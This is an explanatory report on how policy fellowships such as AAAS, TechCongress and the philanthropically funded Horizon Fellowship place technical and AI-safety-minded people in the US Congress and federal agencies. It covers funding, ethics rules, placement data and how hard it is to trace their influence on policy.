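# Policy Fellowships and the Movement of AI Safety Research into Government

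## What a policy fellowship is and how it puts a researcher inside government

A policy fellowship is a paid, fixed-term post, usually for one or two years, in a legislature, government agency or think tank. Fellows tend to be scientists, engineers or other specialists who have never worked in government. An outside body, such as a scientific society or charitable foundation, often pays their salaries, while the host office directs their work. Scientific societies have run such fellowships in the US Congress since the 1970s. Since about 2020, newer programmes have placed people with AI expertise in Congress, US federal agencies and the UK government. Several depend on funding from philanthropists who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, up to human extinction.

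Research on AI safety asks how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of it appears in technical papers, think-tank reports and online essays that legislators have little reason to read. Some of its ideas have still reached laws, executive orders and export rules. One example is the compute threshold, a rule that applies only to AI models whose training took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. The transmission of an idea from research into an official decision can happen on paper, when an official reads a report, or in person, when someone who already holds the idea takes a government job. Anyone deciding whether to fund people or publications has a practical reason to ask which of them mainly brought AI safety research into government.

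### Why Congress is short of technical staff

Congress once had its own technical advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members were tired of relying on the executive branch for expertise. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records Representative Chuck Mosher's complaint in that year's debate that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies. Over the next two decades, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents on subjects from energy to national security.

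In 1995, amid a wider drive to shrink government, Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its budget that year was $22 million, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report by the social science association COSSA. An amendment by Senator Ernest Hollings to save the office failed in the Senate by 54 to 45. The office, which had 143 full-time staff, closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that set it up.

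People still disagree about why Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to the Congressional Research Service, critics at the time complained that its reports took too long for the pace of lawmaking, that some were biased, and above all that it duplicated the work of other bodies. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames the conservative movement and the House Speaker of the day, Newt Gingrich. Erica Goldman, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), gives a less partisan explanation, that too few members ever used the office. She draws on the science policy scholars David Cash and William Clark, who held that advice shapes decisions only when it is salient (it bears on what the decision-maker faces now), credible and legitimate. OTA took most of a decade to earn the trust of both parties,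 and by Goldman's account it had credibility and legitimacy but never salience. Her organisation wants the office back, so she has some reason to prefer a cause that a better design could fix. But if she is right, OTA is early evidence against the view that good publications are enough, because its hundreds of respected reports did not attract enough users to protect its budget.

House committees also lost staff that year, though this gets less attention. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted committee staff from telephone directories, an imperfect but consistent source. The number fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995, and was 1,170 in 2023. Members' own offices did not make up the difference. The law caps each office at 18 permanent employees. The average in 2023 was about 15, and only about eight of them worked in Washington, where they had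 to cover the whole range of federal policy. Claremont McKenna College found that the House budget for hiring office staff fell by 10 percent between 2013 and 2017.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, took over part of the job of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a science unit with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. The offices that write bills still have few specialists. In October 2026, Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that she could find no one on a House member's personal staff who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first, with the title "fellow". Members' offices usually get technical knowledge from committee staff. The majority party hires most of those staff, so the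 few AI specialists change when control of the chamber does.

Agencies began from a stronger position, as Mosher's complaint implies. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the Horizon Fellowship, a Washington programme for emerging technology, thinks they too are now short of technical staff. He told Politico for its 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that ideally every relevant government office would have permanent in-house experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it. He said he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary. He has a stake in this argument, but critics of his funders also told Politico that Washington is short of technical staff.

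AI has revived the campaign to bring back OTA. Tudor (2026) argued for its return in The New Republic in early October, in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. On 29 October five House members, four Democrats and the California Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to create a successor, the Congressional Office of Technology. Their announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, 2026), describes the office as a source of unbiased expertise on AI, fusion and biotechnology. It would have to answer members' questions within two weeks, which addresses the old criticism that OTA was too slow. It could also bring in staff from universities, industry and research groups for up to a year at a time, in effect a fellowship inside a permanent office.

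The prospects for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) are poor for now. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, points out that the sponsors specified no funding and had about two months left on the congressional calendar, and that earlier bills of the kind failed. The most recent request was for $6 million, a little over a quarter of OTA's last budget, unadjusted for inflation. In the meantime, Congress relies on outside experts. Kate Kohn, in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), describes the current sources of expertise as fellowships and draft bills from AI companies' lobbyists.

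### The steps of a placement

The Horizon Fellowship's 2027 intake follows the usual sequence. Applications closed on 30 August 2026. Selected fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, so they can keep their existing jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos and analysing policy, and finish with a weekend in Washington, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). An interview in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* puts the training at roughly ten weeks. That is enough time to learn what a committee does and who matters on it, but not how to draft a statute, so fellows learn the rest at work.

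Matching comes next, in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and the programme makes introductions, comments on applications and prepares them for interviews. Hosts also have a say. House members, for instance, have the right to select or approve the fellows who work for them. A senator's office with no interest in AI is therefore unlikely to end up with an AI fellow.

The fellow starts full-time by the summer, with one to two years of funding. The salary normally comes from outside the host office. The Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices* lists sponsoring employers and professional associations as typical payers, and adds that a congressional office does not usually create a fellowship on its own. The host office assigns and supervises the fellow's work. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich told Politico that his Horizon fellow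 always worked under senior aides and legislative staff, and the House Science Committee gave a similar account of its own fellow. Fellows also spend some time on their programme's own events. In the American Political Science Association's much older congressional fellowship, fellows agree with their host offices on time off for these events, according to APSA's *Fellowship FAQs*.

One organisation therefore pays the fellow while another supervises them. A public dispute arose in 2023 over how this affects fellows' loyalties.

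When the funding ends, some fellows get a second year, some leave, and some stay permanently. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, hired its Horizon fellow as a full-time employee. Permanent hiring may do more to bring research into government than the fellowship itself, because a permanent aide can contribute for years and no longer needs a sponsor.

### Which rules govern which placement

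The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets non-profits pay fellows working in the federal government. Politico reported in 2023 that it also covers fellows "working on Capitol Hill", but the statute gives little support for this.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) allows temporary postings between federal agencies and universities, state, local and tribal governments, and certain other organisations. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the head of the agency may extend it by two more. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, a non-profit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is offering advisory, research, educational or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. The agency and the sending organisation agree on who pays the salary.

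Whether this route can place a researcher in a congressional office depends on the definition of "Federal agency" in section 3371. The definition covers executive agencies, military departments and the courts. In the legislative branch, it lists the Library of Congress, the Botanic Garden, the Government Publishing Office, the Congressional Budget Office, the Architect of the Capitol and the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed more than thirty years ago. It does not list the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, so these offices could still be covered. But a senator's personal office does not much resemble the listed agencies, and each chamber has its own rules for people in this position.

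House Rule 24, which dates from 1977, forbids members to run their offices on private money. The House Ethics Committee soon extended the ban to free labour, reasoning that a donated worker is no different from donated cash, but fellowships are an exception. The committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) defines a fellow as someone who works temporarily in a House office as part of an established mid-career education programme, while a sponsoring employer continues to pay their usual salary. An organisation with no ties to the office must run the programme, and members may not raise money for a scheme that staffs their own offices. Members also may not give the fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's own knowledge. For example, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may spend a year with the Science Committee if she does not work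 on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

This exception fits technology fellowships poorly in two ways. It covers programmes that primarily benefit the fellow's education, "as opposed to primarily benefiting the Member or office", but the usual argument for placing AI specialists in Congress is that the office needs educating. Enforcement is also weak by design. The Ethics Committee concedes that House rules technically cannot bind people who are not House employees, which includes fellows on outside pay, so it can only recommend that offices get their fellows to agree to behave as if they were employees.

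The Senate relies more on disclosure. Under Rule XLI (*United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*), no office may use someone full-time for more than 90 days in a year unless that person is a government employee or agrees in writing to follow the Senate Code of Official Conduct. If someone on outside pay stays longer than four weeks, the supervisor must also report who is paying and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) sends both forms to the Office of Public Records. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, noted that the public could see these forms but could not get them electronically, and urged the House to adopt its own disclosure rule. POGO found in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* that some fellows had worked on issues directly related to the organisations paying them.

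The Intergovernmental Personnel Act can govern a posting to an executive agency, while House Rule 24 and its fellowship exception govern postings to the House, and Senate Rule XLI governs those to the Senate. A fellow at a think tank is an ordinary private employee, so none of these rules apply. An agency may also lend its own staff to a House committee for up to a year, but not to a member's personal office.

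### How officials use research, and how to trace an idea

Placing a researcher in government does not determine how officials will use the research. In a 1979 article, the American sociologist Carol Weiss listed seven meanings of "using" research, of which later writers have mostly worked with three. Officials use research instrumentally when a finding settles a particular decision. For example, a committee setting a compute threshold might ask how many operations it takes to train current models and write the answer into the bill. Officials use research conceptually when it changes how they think. An aide who has come to see AI models as products that government might test before release will read later bills differently, without being able to say which paper changed their view. Officials use research politically to support a position they already hold. A senator who favours licensing, under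 which a company needs government permission to build or release certain models, may cite a study that played no part in forming that view.

Weiss thought the slow, conceptual use of research was probably the most common kind. This makes influence hard to measure by counting citations, because political use can produce many citations without changing anything, while conceptual use may produce none. Fellows are well placed for conceptual use because they spend a year talking to the same few colleagues, but influence through conversation is hard to document.

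Tracing a policy back to its origins therefore means asking where someone first wrote the idea down, who brought it into government, and what evidence shows that this person made a difference.

Dates are the main evidence of where an idea originated. If a proposal was in print years before the fellow arrived, the fellow at most brought it into government. If it first appears in an internal memo, a paper published afterwards may only restate more clearly what officials had already decided. Identifying who brought an idea in requires finding a named person who held a known post at a known time. That person need not be a fellow, since expert witnesses, political appointees, lobbyists and career officials who read research also bring ideas into government.

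It is much harder to show that the person or paper that brought an idea into government made a difference, because that requires judging what would have happened without them. Offices and fellows choose each other, so an office that already wants AI legislation is the one most likely to take an AI fellow, and the bill that follows looks the same whether the fellow caused it or only drafted it. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after the fellow arrived, distinctive wording from the fellow's earlier work, or a comparison with similar offices that sought a fellow and did not get one. Participants' own accounts are also unreliable, since programmes have reason to overstate a fellow's influence to impress donors, while offices have reason to understate it to look independent. When Politico asked whether a Horizon fellow was helping with Senator Richard Blumenthal's licensing plans,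 his spokesperson would not say, and replied that the senator "makes his own, independent decisions on policy".

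## TechCongress and the AAAS science fellowships

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and TechCongress were placing technical people in Congress before donors concerned about AI safety took much interest in Washington. AAAS has run its fellowships since 1973, and Travis Moore, a former House aide, founded TechCongress in 2015. Neither programme recruits around a shared research agenda, so their records show how congressional offices use technical experts who do not share a cause.

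### Scientists on loan from their societies

The AAAS fellowships grew out of a student workshop on how the US government makes decisions about science and technology, which Joel Primack, then a physics graduate student at Stanford, led with three colleagues in 1969 and 1970. They drew up a questionnaire for Congress, which a senator and a representative from California circulated to other members. Primack recalls that the two most popular proposals were a science advisory agency, much like the later Office of Technology Assessment, and a scheme for scientists to spend a year on congressional staffs, which then included only two physicists with doctorates. The AAAS treasurer, William Golden, asked Primack for the names of members who would take a fellow and of young scientists who would go. Primack supplied them, and Golden wrote a personal cheque to start the programme. The fellowships have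 outlasted the Office of Technology Assessment, probably in part because they cost Congress almost nothing.

Scientific societies paid for the early fellows. In the 1977–78 year, 12 sponsors supported 18 fellows, according to Scribner and Shoaf's 1977 review, *Four years of Congressional Science Fellows*. AAAS ran the orientation and surveyed Congress for openings, and fellows then found their own offices by mutual agreement. Other societies still matter to the congressional fellowships because AAAS has described itself as sponsoring only two places in Congress, compared with more than 150 in the executive branch.

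Agencies that host fellows may also pay for them. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) hosted 133 AAAS fellows between September 2018 and January 2022. USAID funded and supervised the fellows, the contractor All Native Managed Services employed them, and AAAS recruited and trained them, according to the contractor's *2018-2022 Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report*. This arrangement avoids the split loyalties that worry critics of outside pay, but it makes the number of fellows depend on agency budgets.

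The programme grew from seven fellows in 1973 to 281 in 2024–25, and AAAS's *Program History* puts the number of alumni at 4,645. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2025) lists 148 fellows in the next class, with 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. Six of the congressional fellows belonged to an AI cohort first funded by technology companies. Upheaval in federal agencies, including the Trump administration's dismantling of USAID in 2025, probably explains much of the fall in numbers.

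Other governments have copied the model. California set up a fellowship for its state legislature in 2009 with a $3.5 million matching grant from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation (Alberts, 2025). Australia began placing scientists in federal departments in 2018, and a former fellow describes the scheme in *From Bench to Bureaucracy*.

### What AAAS alumni went on to do

Most of the evidence on the AAAS fellowships concerns careers. Of the 37 fellows who had finished by January 1977, 18 chose careers in public policy or public service and 17 went back to their previous positions, according to Scribner and Shoaf. AAAS later estimated that 40 to 50 percent of fellows work in policy in the year after their fellowship, 20 to 25 percent return to their old sector, and a similar share move on to something new, according to the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. The proportion staying in policy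 has therefore changed little over several decades.

Many of these scientists presumably wanted to change careers before they applied, so the figures overstate what the fellowship caused. Harvard's People Lab used a better method to study other public-sector fellowships, comparing fellows with finalists who did not take part. The finalists were more likely than fellows to end up in education, professional services or the private sector. Even that comparison is imperfect, because finalists who turn down a place may care less about government work.

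Evidence on influence is weaker still. AAAS's *About Alumni* reports that 76 percent of alumni, by their own account, continued to advocate for a specific policy. At USAID, programme managers asked each fellow's supervisor how far they agreed that the fellow's scientific input was "evident in office work". A supervisor can agree without being able to point to any decision that the fellow changed.

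Ozone protection is a more specific example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland reported that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. William Moomaw, a chemist at Williams College, worked on the issue as an AAAS fellow on Senator Dale Bumpers's staff in 1975–76. In 1977 Congress added ozone protection to the Clean Air Act. Scribner and Shoaf credit Moomaw with a key role, though both worked for societies that sponsored fellows. Moomaw was more cautious, telling them that so many people shape a bill before it passes that a fellow often cannot recognise the original contribution, "let alone take credit for it".

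The paper was already news before Moomaw reached the Senate. He may have helped a senator understand and act on it, but nobody can separate his influence from that of the press, the expert witnesses and other staff. Another early fellow, Arthur Silverstein, pointed out that a fellow's most valuable work may be preventing something, such as a senator's ill-considered position or a badly timed hearing, and that this leaves even less trace.

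### TechCongress: who goes where

Moore had been legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. When National Security Agency surveillance became a major issue in Congress, he realised that he did not understand the technology and could not find anyone there who did, according to Roll Call's *Bridging Technology and Policy, One Fellow at a Time* (2015). He modelled TechCongress on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's fellowship, which brings health professionals to Congress for a year, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The think tank New America housed TechCongress until 2021. New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* names only one early funder, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who gave seed money.

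TechCongress's first class, in 2016, had two fellows. The 2018 class had six, and by the end of 2025 the program had placed 130. Fellows are mostly engineers, data scientists and product managers, and few have the doctorate that AAAS fellows usually have. They spend three weeks in January learning how to write memos and plan hearings, then interview with congressional offices in February and March.

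TechCongress (2026) says that equal numbers of fellows join Democratic and Republican offices. Placements over the past two years were close to equal. Sixteen fellows arrived in January 2026. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) gives placements for 15 of them, and its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists no office for the sixteenth. The table below counts these 15 placements and the 14 in its *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. The topic counts overlap because most fellows cover several topics.

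| Fellows in Congress | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total placed | 14 | 15 |
| Democratic offices or committee staff | 6 | 8 |
| Republican offices or committee staff | 7 | 6 |
| Party not stated | 1 | 1 |
| House | 9 | 10 |
| Senate | 5 | 5 |
| Work includes AI | 8 | 9 |
| Work includes privacy | 2 | 5 |
| Work includes cybersecurity | 2 | 3 |
| Work includes antitrust | 3 | 1 |
| Work includes export controls | 2 | 1 |

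AI is the most common topic in both years, but no fellow's listed topics include AI safety. The fellows' AI work covers data centres and the power grid, the future of work, free speech, health care and military uses. The closest matches to AI safety in 2026 are a fellow working on AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz and another whose topics for Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez include AI regulation. The descriptions are only a line or two long, so either fellow may in practice spend months testing dangerous models. Still, a programme focused mainly on catastrophic risk would be unlikely to produce this range of topics.

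TechCongress also placed six "AI Security fellows" in the executive branch in 2025, and their work is much closer to AI safety. It lists five of them under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, although it describes one of the five as serving the health department. Ben Edelman, a computer scientist, leads CAISI's team on the security of AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Jason Liang, a former House technology fellow, works with AI developers to evaluate their systems for national security risks. A fellow's subject depends on the host office, so these fellows work on AI risks because that is CAISI's job, while one who joins a senator interested in privacy works on privacy.

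### Two contributions and the evidence for them

TechCongress credits its fellows with helping to draft a House report on technology monopolies, managing the investigation into a Facebook whistleblower's allegations, and securing a ban on imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. Its list of these achievements does not name the fellows or explain what they did.

Senator Ron Wyden and two Democratic colleagues introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 to make large companies assess their automated decision systems for bias and other harms. B Cavello joined Wyden's office as a TechCongress fellow in 2021 and, by TechCongress's account, supported its work on algorithmic accountability. In February 2022 the sponsors introduced a rewritten version, which added a requirement that companies report on their assessments to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission would publish some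 of the information and hire 75 more staff. Congress has passed neither version.

Cavello could not have been the source of the idea, since the bill was two years old when the fellowship began. Cavello may have contributed to the rewrite, because the text changed substantially around the time of Cavello's year in Wyden's office. But the office was already unusually strong on technology and had hired an earlier TechCongress fellow, Chris Soghoian, as permanent staff. Without the drafts or a colleague's account, nobody outside the office can tell which changes were Cavello's.

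TechCongress also says a fellow helped organise the hearing on 16 May 2023 at which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing regime, which Congress has not enacted. The hearing is the item on TechCongress's list closest to AI safety, but it is also the weakest evidence of a fellow's influence. Helping to organise it could mean choosing the witnesses and drafting the questions, or just handling logistics. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier, and senators would very likely have called Altman without a fellow's help.

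### Expertise without a shared agenda

In 2018 TechCongress commissioned a study of its fellows' work. *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr 2018) is based on interviews with ten fellows and seven of their supervisors. It was not designed to look for weaknesses, as an ordinary evaluation would be, and it includes only participants' accounts, but it is still informative about how fellows spent their time. Seven of the ten had used letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, and six had staffed hearings. Only two had worked on bills, which take longer and are harder to write.

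Fellows and supervisors valued meetings with lobbyists and company representatives, because a fellow who knew how a product worked could tell when the visitors were bluffing. One fellow called other offices to talk them out of technology proposals that seemed misguided, and sometimes succeeded. A count of bills would not capture this kind of influence, which Silverstein had described forty years earlier.

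Fellows' subjects depend largely on the host office's interests. In seven of ten cases, fellows and supervisors said the office took a fellow because of the member's committee assignments, and Shorr describes TechCongress as "agnostic" about which technology issues offices pursue. One fellow described the job as finding out what the member cared about and then working out where technical knowledge could help. A supervisor said the office kept fellows away from politically charged topics. Another supervisor found AAAS fellows slower than TechCongress fellows to move beyond their research specialty, which suggests that deep expertise in one field can be a handicap in an office that covers many subjects.

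Supervisors also told Shorr that the best fellows pushed their offices a little. One of the fellows with the most policy experience denied that technical skill explained their success: "I'm an activist more than a technologist." One interview proves little, but it suggests that in AI safety, too, a fellow who arrives with a cause and knows how to pursue it may change more than one who only knows the technology. That is also why people might worry about who chooses the causes.

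Fellows gain more room to act on their own ideas if they stay after the fellowship. According to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 35 of its 130 fellows, about 27 percent, became congressional staff. Scribner and Shoaf put the figure for the early AAAS fellows at about 35 percent. Five of the 14 congressional fellows from 2025 took permanent posts, four of them with their host offices. One, Rahul Hebbar, worked on export controls as a fellow with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and now covers them on its professional staff.

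Primack, who did much to create the congressional science fellowships, never expected them to change Congress's mind on their own. In a 1974 book, he and the physicist Frank von Hippel concluded that scientists inside government can help officials carry out their decisions better, but that reversing a decision usually takes outside pressure. If they were right, a TechCongress fellow in an office that has never considered catastrophic risk from AI would probably help it ask better questions about data centres or privacy. Catastrophic risk would come up only if the fellow arrived already concerned about it or the office heard about it from someone else.

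## The Horizon Fellowship

The Horizon Fellowship's first call for applicants appeared in 2021 under the name of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. (It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) Open Philanthropy was looking for people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. It said that managing those effects was one of its top priorities and that it expected US policy to shape them. It cited the AAAS fellowships and TechCongress as similar programmes that had worked.

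### From a trial run to an institute

Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the new programme, had a doctorate in political science and had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. He then joined the team that launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. While hiring for CSET in 2019, he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that they were risky to hire, and that it was often easier to take on policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He found few programmes to send the technical candidates to. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, already knew him and agreed to try out a fellowship. Zwetsloot had no non-profit of his own, so the programme began inside Open Philanthropy.

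Zwetsloot has described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as hands-off from the beginning and says he ran the project independently. The 2021 call gave Open Philanthropy a larger formal role than this suggests. Open Philanthropy could pay some fellows directly through scholarship grants, and a fellow could stay for a second term only if Open Philanthropy, the host and the fellow all agreed. Both accounts could be true if Zwetsloot was making these decisions in Open Philanthropy's name.

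The first class had 15 fellows and cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 a fellow, according to Open Philanthropy's grant record from January 2022. This covered payments to fellows and some of their hosts, as well as the programme's running costs. Open Philanthropy ran this class itself, though newspapers often call the grant Horizon's seed money. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the non-profit that took over the fellowship, was founded in 2022 and spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence.

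Much larger grants followed. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The table below shows the four largest of these grants and the funding for the first class.

| Year | Source | Amount | Do the records name the original donor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy, for the first class | $2.9 million | Yes |
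| 2022 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | No |
| 2023 | Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation | $11.8 million | Yes |
| 2024 | National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | No |
| 2024 | Vanguard Charitable | $3.4 million | No |

The three sources with unnamed donors manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let a giver recommend grants while the public filing shows only the fund's manager. They supplied about 58 percent of the $30.1 million. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon needed to raise money from a wide range of sources. The 2024 figures include no grant from Good Ventures, which looks like progress, but outsiders can't tell how many people gave the donor-advised money, or whether Moskovitz is one of them. Apart from Good Ventures, the identifiable donors gave far less. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, for example, contributed $75,000,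 and the Maurice Amado Foundation $25,000.

Horizon's policy is to refuse money from anyone who appears to want particular policy outcomes from the fellowship. This excludes a donor who wants a specific bill, but not one who thinks that AI may be dangerous and that people who understand it should work in government, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021. The press dispute later in 2023 was about whether such a donor has a conflict of interest.

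Horizon also passes money on to other programmes. According to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, its 2023 accounts list fellowship grants of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, plus $150,000 in general support for AAAS. The older fellowships therefore have some connection to the network of donors behind Horizon.

### Choosing, training and paying fellows

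Applicants for the 2027 class answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. They need no policy experience and choose one of three tracks: Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time work experience, may apply only to think tanks. Horizon has made at least one exception to a similar rule. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* profiles a 2025 graduate who joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee as a Horizon fellow, the first to go to Congress straight from an undergraduate degree.

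Training in 2022 lasted eight weeks, at about seven hours a week. It now lasts ten weeks, according to a notice posted by Rutgers. In the first year, fellows bound for Congress instead started with three weeks of full-time training in Washington, run by a partner organisation. Open Philanthropy did not name the partner, but it was probably TechCongress, whose own training follows the same pattern.

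Offices want these fellows partly because they don't have to pay them. Open Philanthropy wrote in its call that TechCongress had received seven offers for every fellow it selected in 2020, and that 100 congressional offices had been interested in 30 AAAS fellows the year before. Most Horizon fellows also get several offers, according to the 2027 call that Binghamton University posted. A fellow's own priorities may matter most when choosing among those offers. A fellow who worries about catastrophic risk can pick a senator on the relevant committee over one who wants help with rural broadband.

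The standard salary will have risen 24 percent in four years, from $105,000 in 2023 to $130,000 for the 2027 class, and the junior salary from $70,000 to $78,000. The 2027 fellows will also receive $17,000 in place of benefits and up to $6,000 for professional development and relocation. A new senior grade, for people with 12 or more years of experience, starts at $190,000. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon should not pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The rise in the standard salary is somewhat at odds with that reasoning, although Horizon has little choice if it wants experienced engineers, who can earn high salaries at AI companies.

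### Where fellows go

Ten of the 15 fellows in the first class went to think tanks, including the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Three went to federal agencies and two to the Senate. The agency fellows worked on cybersecurity, defence policy and pandemic response. The fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services helped run the government's free COVID test and mask programme, which Zwetsloot cited as a highlight of the year.

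Think-tank fellows mostly write. Open Philanthropy expected its experienced think-tank fellows to lead research projects, publish reports and brief officials. This complicates using Horizon to compare the influence of people with that of publications, because two-thirds of its first class were paid to produce publications. Some later moved into government, since a fellow may spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress or an agency.

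The programme has since grown, with 20 fellows in its second class and 27 in its 2025 class. In a job advert from early 2026, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service says it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and helped over 150 people into policy work. The larger number must include people from its other activities, such as its career accelerator, who may have received much less help than a fully funded year in a Senate office.

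Congress still takes a minority of fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published after August 2025, counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Those 15 would be a little under a fifth of roughly 80 placements, though the newspaper may not have included every committee post.

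### What the alumni figures can show

Horizon says that more than 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs after their fellowships. An assessment for donors, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the figure at 100 percent when Horizon had placed a little over 50 fellows. AAAS estimates the figure for its own fellows at 40 to 50 percent.

Horizon and AAAS select different people, so the gap in retention between them doesn't show that Horizon does something better. Many AAAS fellows are scientists who want a year in Washington before returning to research, while Horizon looks for people who want to stay. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that, given its mission, Horizon has to choose people willing to live on public-sector salaries in the long run. Selecting such people would produce high retention even if the training and placements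 added nothing. The definitions also differ, because Horizon presumably counts a job at a think tank as a policy job.

Horizon can't tell from the 90 percent figure alone how much the fellowship changed fellows' careers. To find out, it would need to follow similar applicants whom it turned down, much as Harvard's People Lab followed finalists for other fellowships. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of the finalists who narrowly missed a place found policy jobs anyway. The fellowship would then have changed the careers of about 20 fellows in every hundred. If only 20 percent of those finalists had found policy jobs, it would have changed the careers of about 70.

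Horizon is well placed to run this comparison because it already interviews finalists and gives them a work test. It could compare the applicants just above its cut-off with those just below, who should differ little in ability or motivation. With 27 fellows and 27 rejected finalists, a gap of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so one class would not be enough to show whether the gap was real. Pooling 80 of each would reduce the margin to about 12 points. Some rejected finalists might also join TechCongress or AAAS instead, perhaps on money that came from Horizon, and the comparison would then understate what fellowships in general achieve.

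A notice for the 2024 class, copied into the online post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, claimed a 100 percent success rate in placing the first two classes. Under the 2021 rules, an applicant became a "fellow" only after finding a host, and anyone who didn't find one in time left the programme. If Horizon counted only official fellows, the rate was 100 percent by definition. Its current claim of "nearly 100%" is more informative because it implies that Horizon also counts people who fail to find a host.

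Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, all of whom said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence that the fellowship affects careers, but fellows are likely to speak well of an organisation that has just given them a year's salary and a new profession. Founders Pledge judged that it was too early to evaluate the effect on careers with confidence.

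Even a proper comparison would measure effects on careers but not on policy. A fellow who takes a permanent job in an agency may displace another applicant who would have done it nearly as well. But an office that gets a free extra aide during the fellowship year probably does not dismiss anyone to make room. Horizon's counterfactual influence on policy may therefore be easiest to see in what an office did while a fellow was there.

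### Fellows in the Senate, 2023 and 2024

Few new programmes get people as close to the centre of a legislative effort as the Horizon Fellowship did in the Senate in 2023. That year the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, set out to prepare legislation on AI with three colleagues, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarised Politico's reporting that October, noted that all three had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing plan on the Judiciary Committee.

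Heinrich had already founded the Senate's AI caucus when Max Katz joined his office in the first Horizon class in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT made AI a priority for the rest of the chamber. The office said that senior staff always supervised its Horizon fellow, which makes it unlikely that the fellow set the senator's policy. The fellow may still have written the first drafts of memos or bills, which a senior aide could then have changed a great deal or hardly at all.

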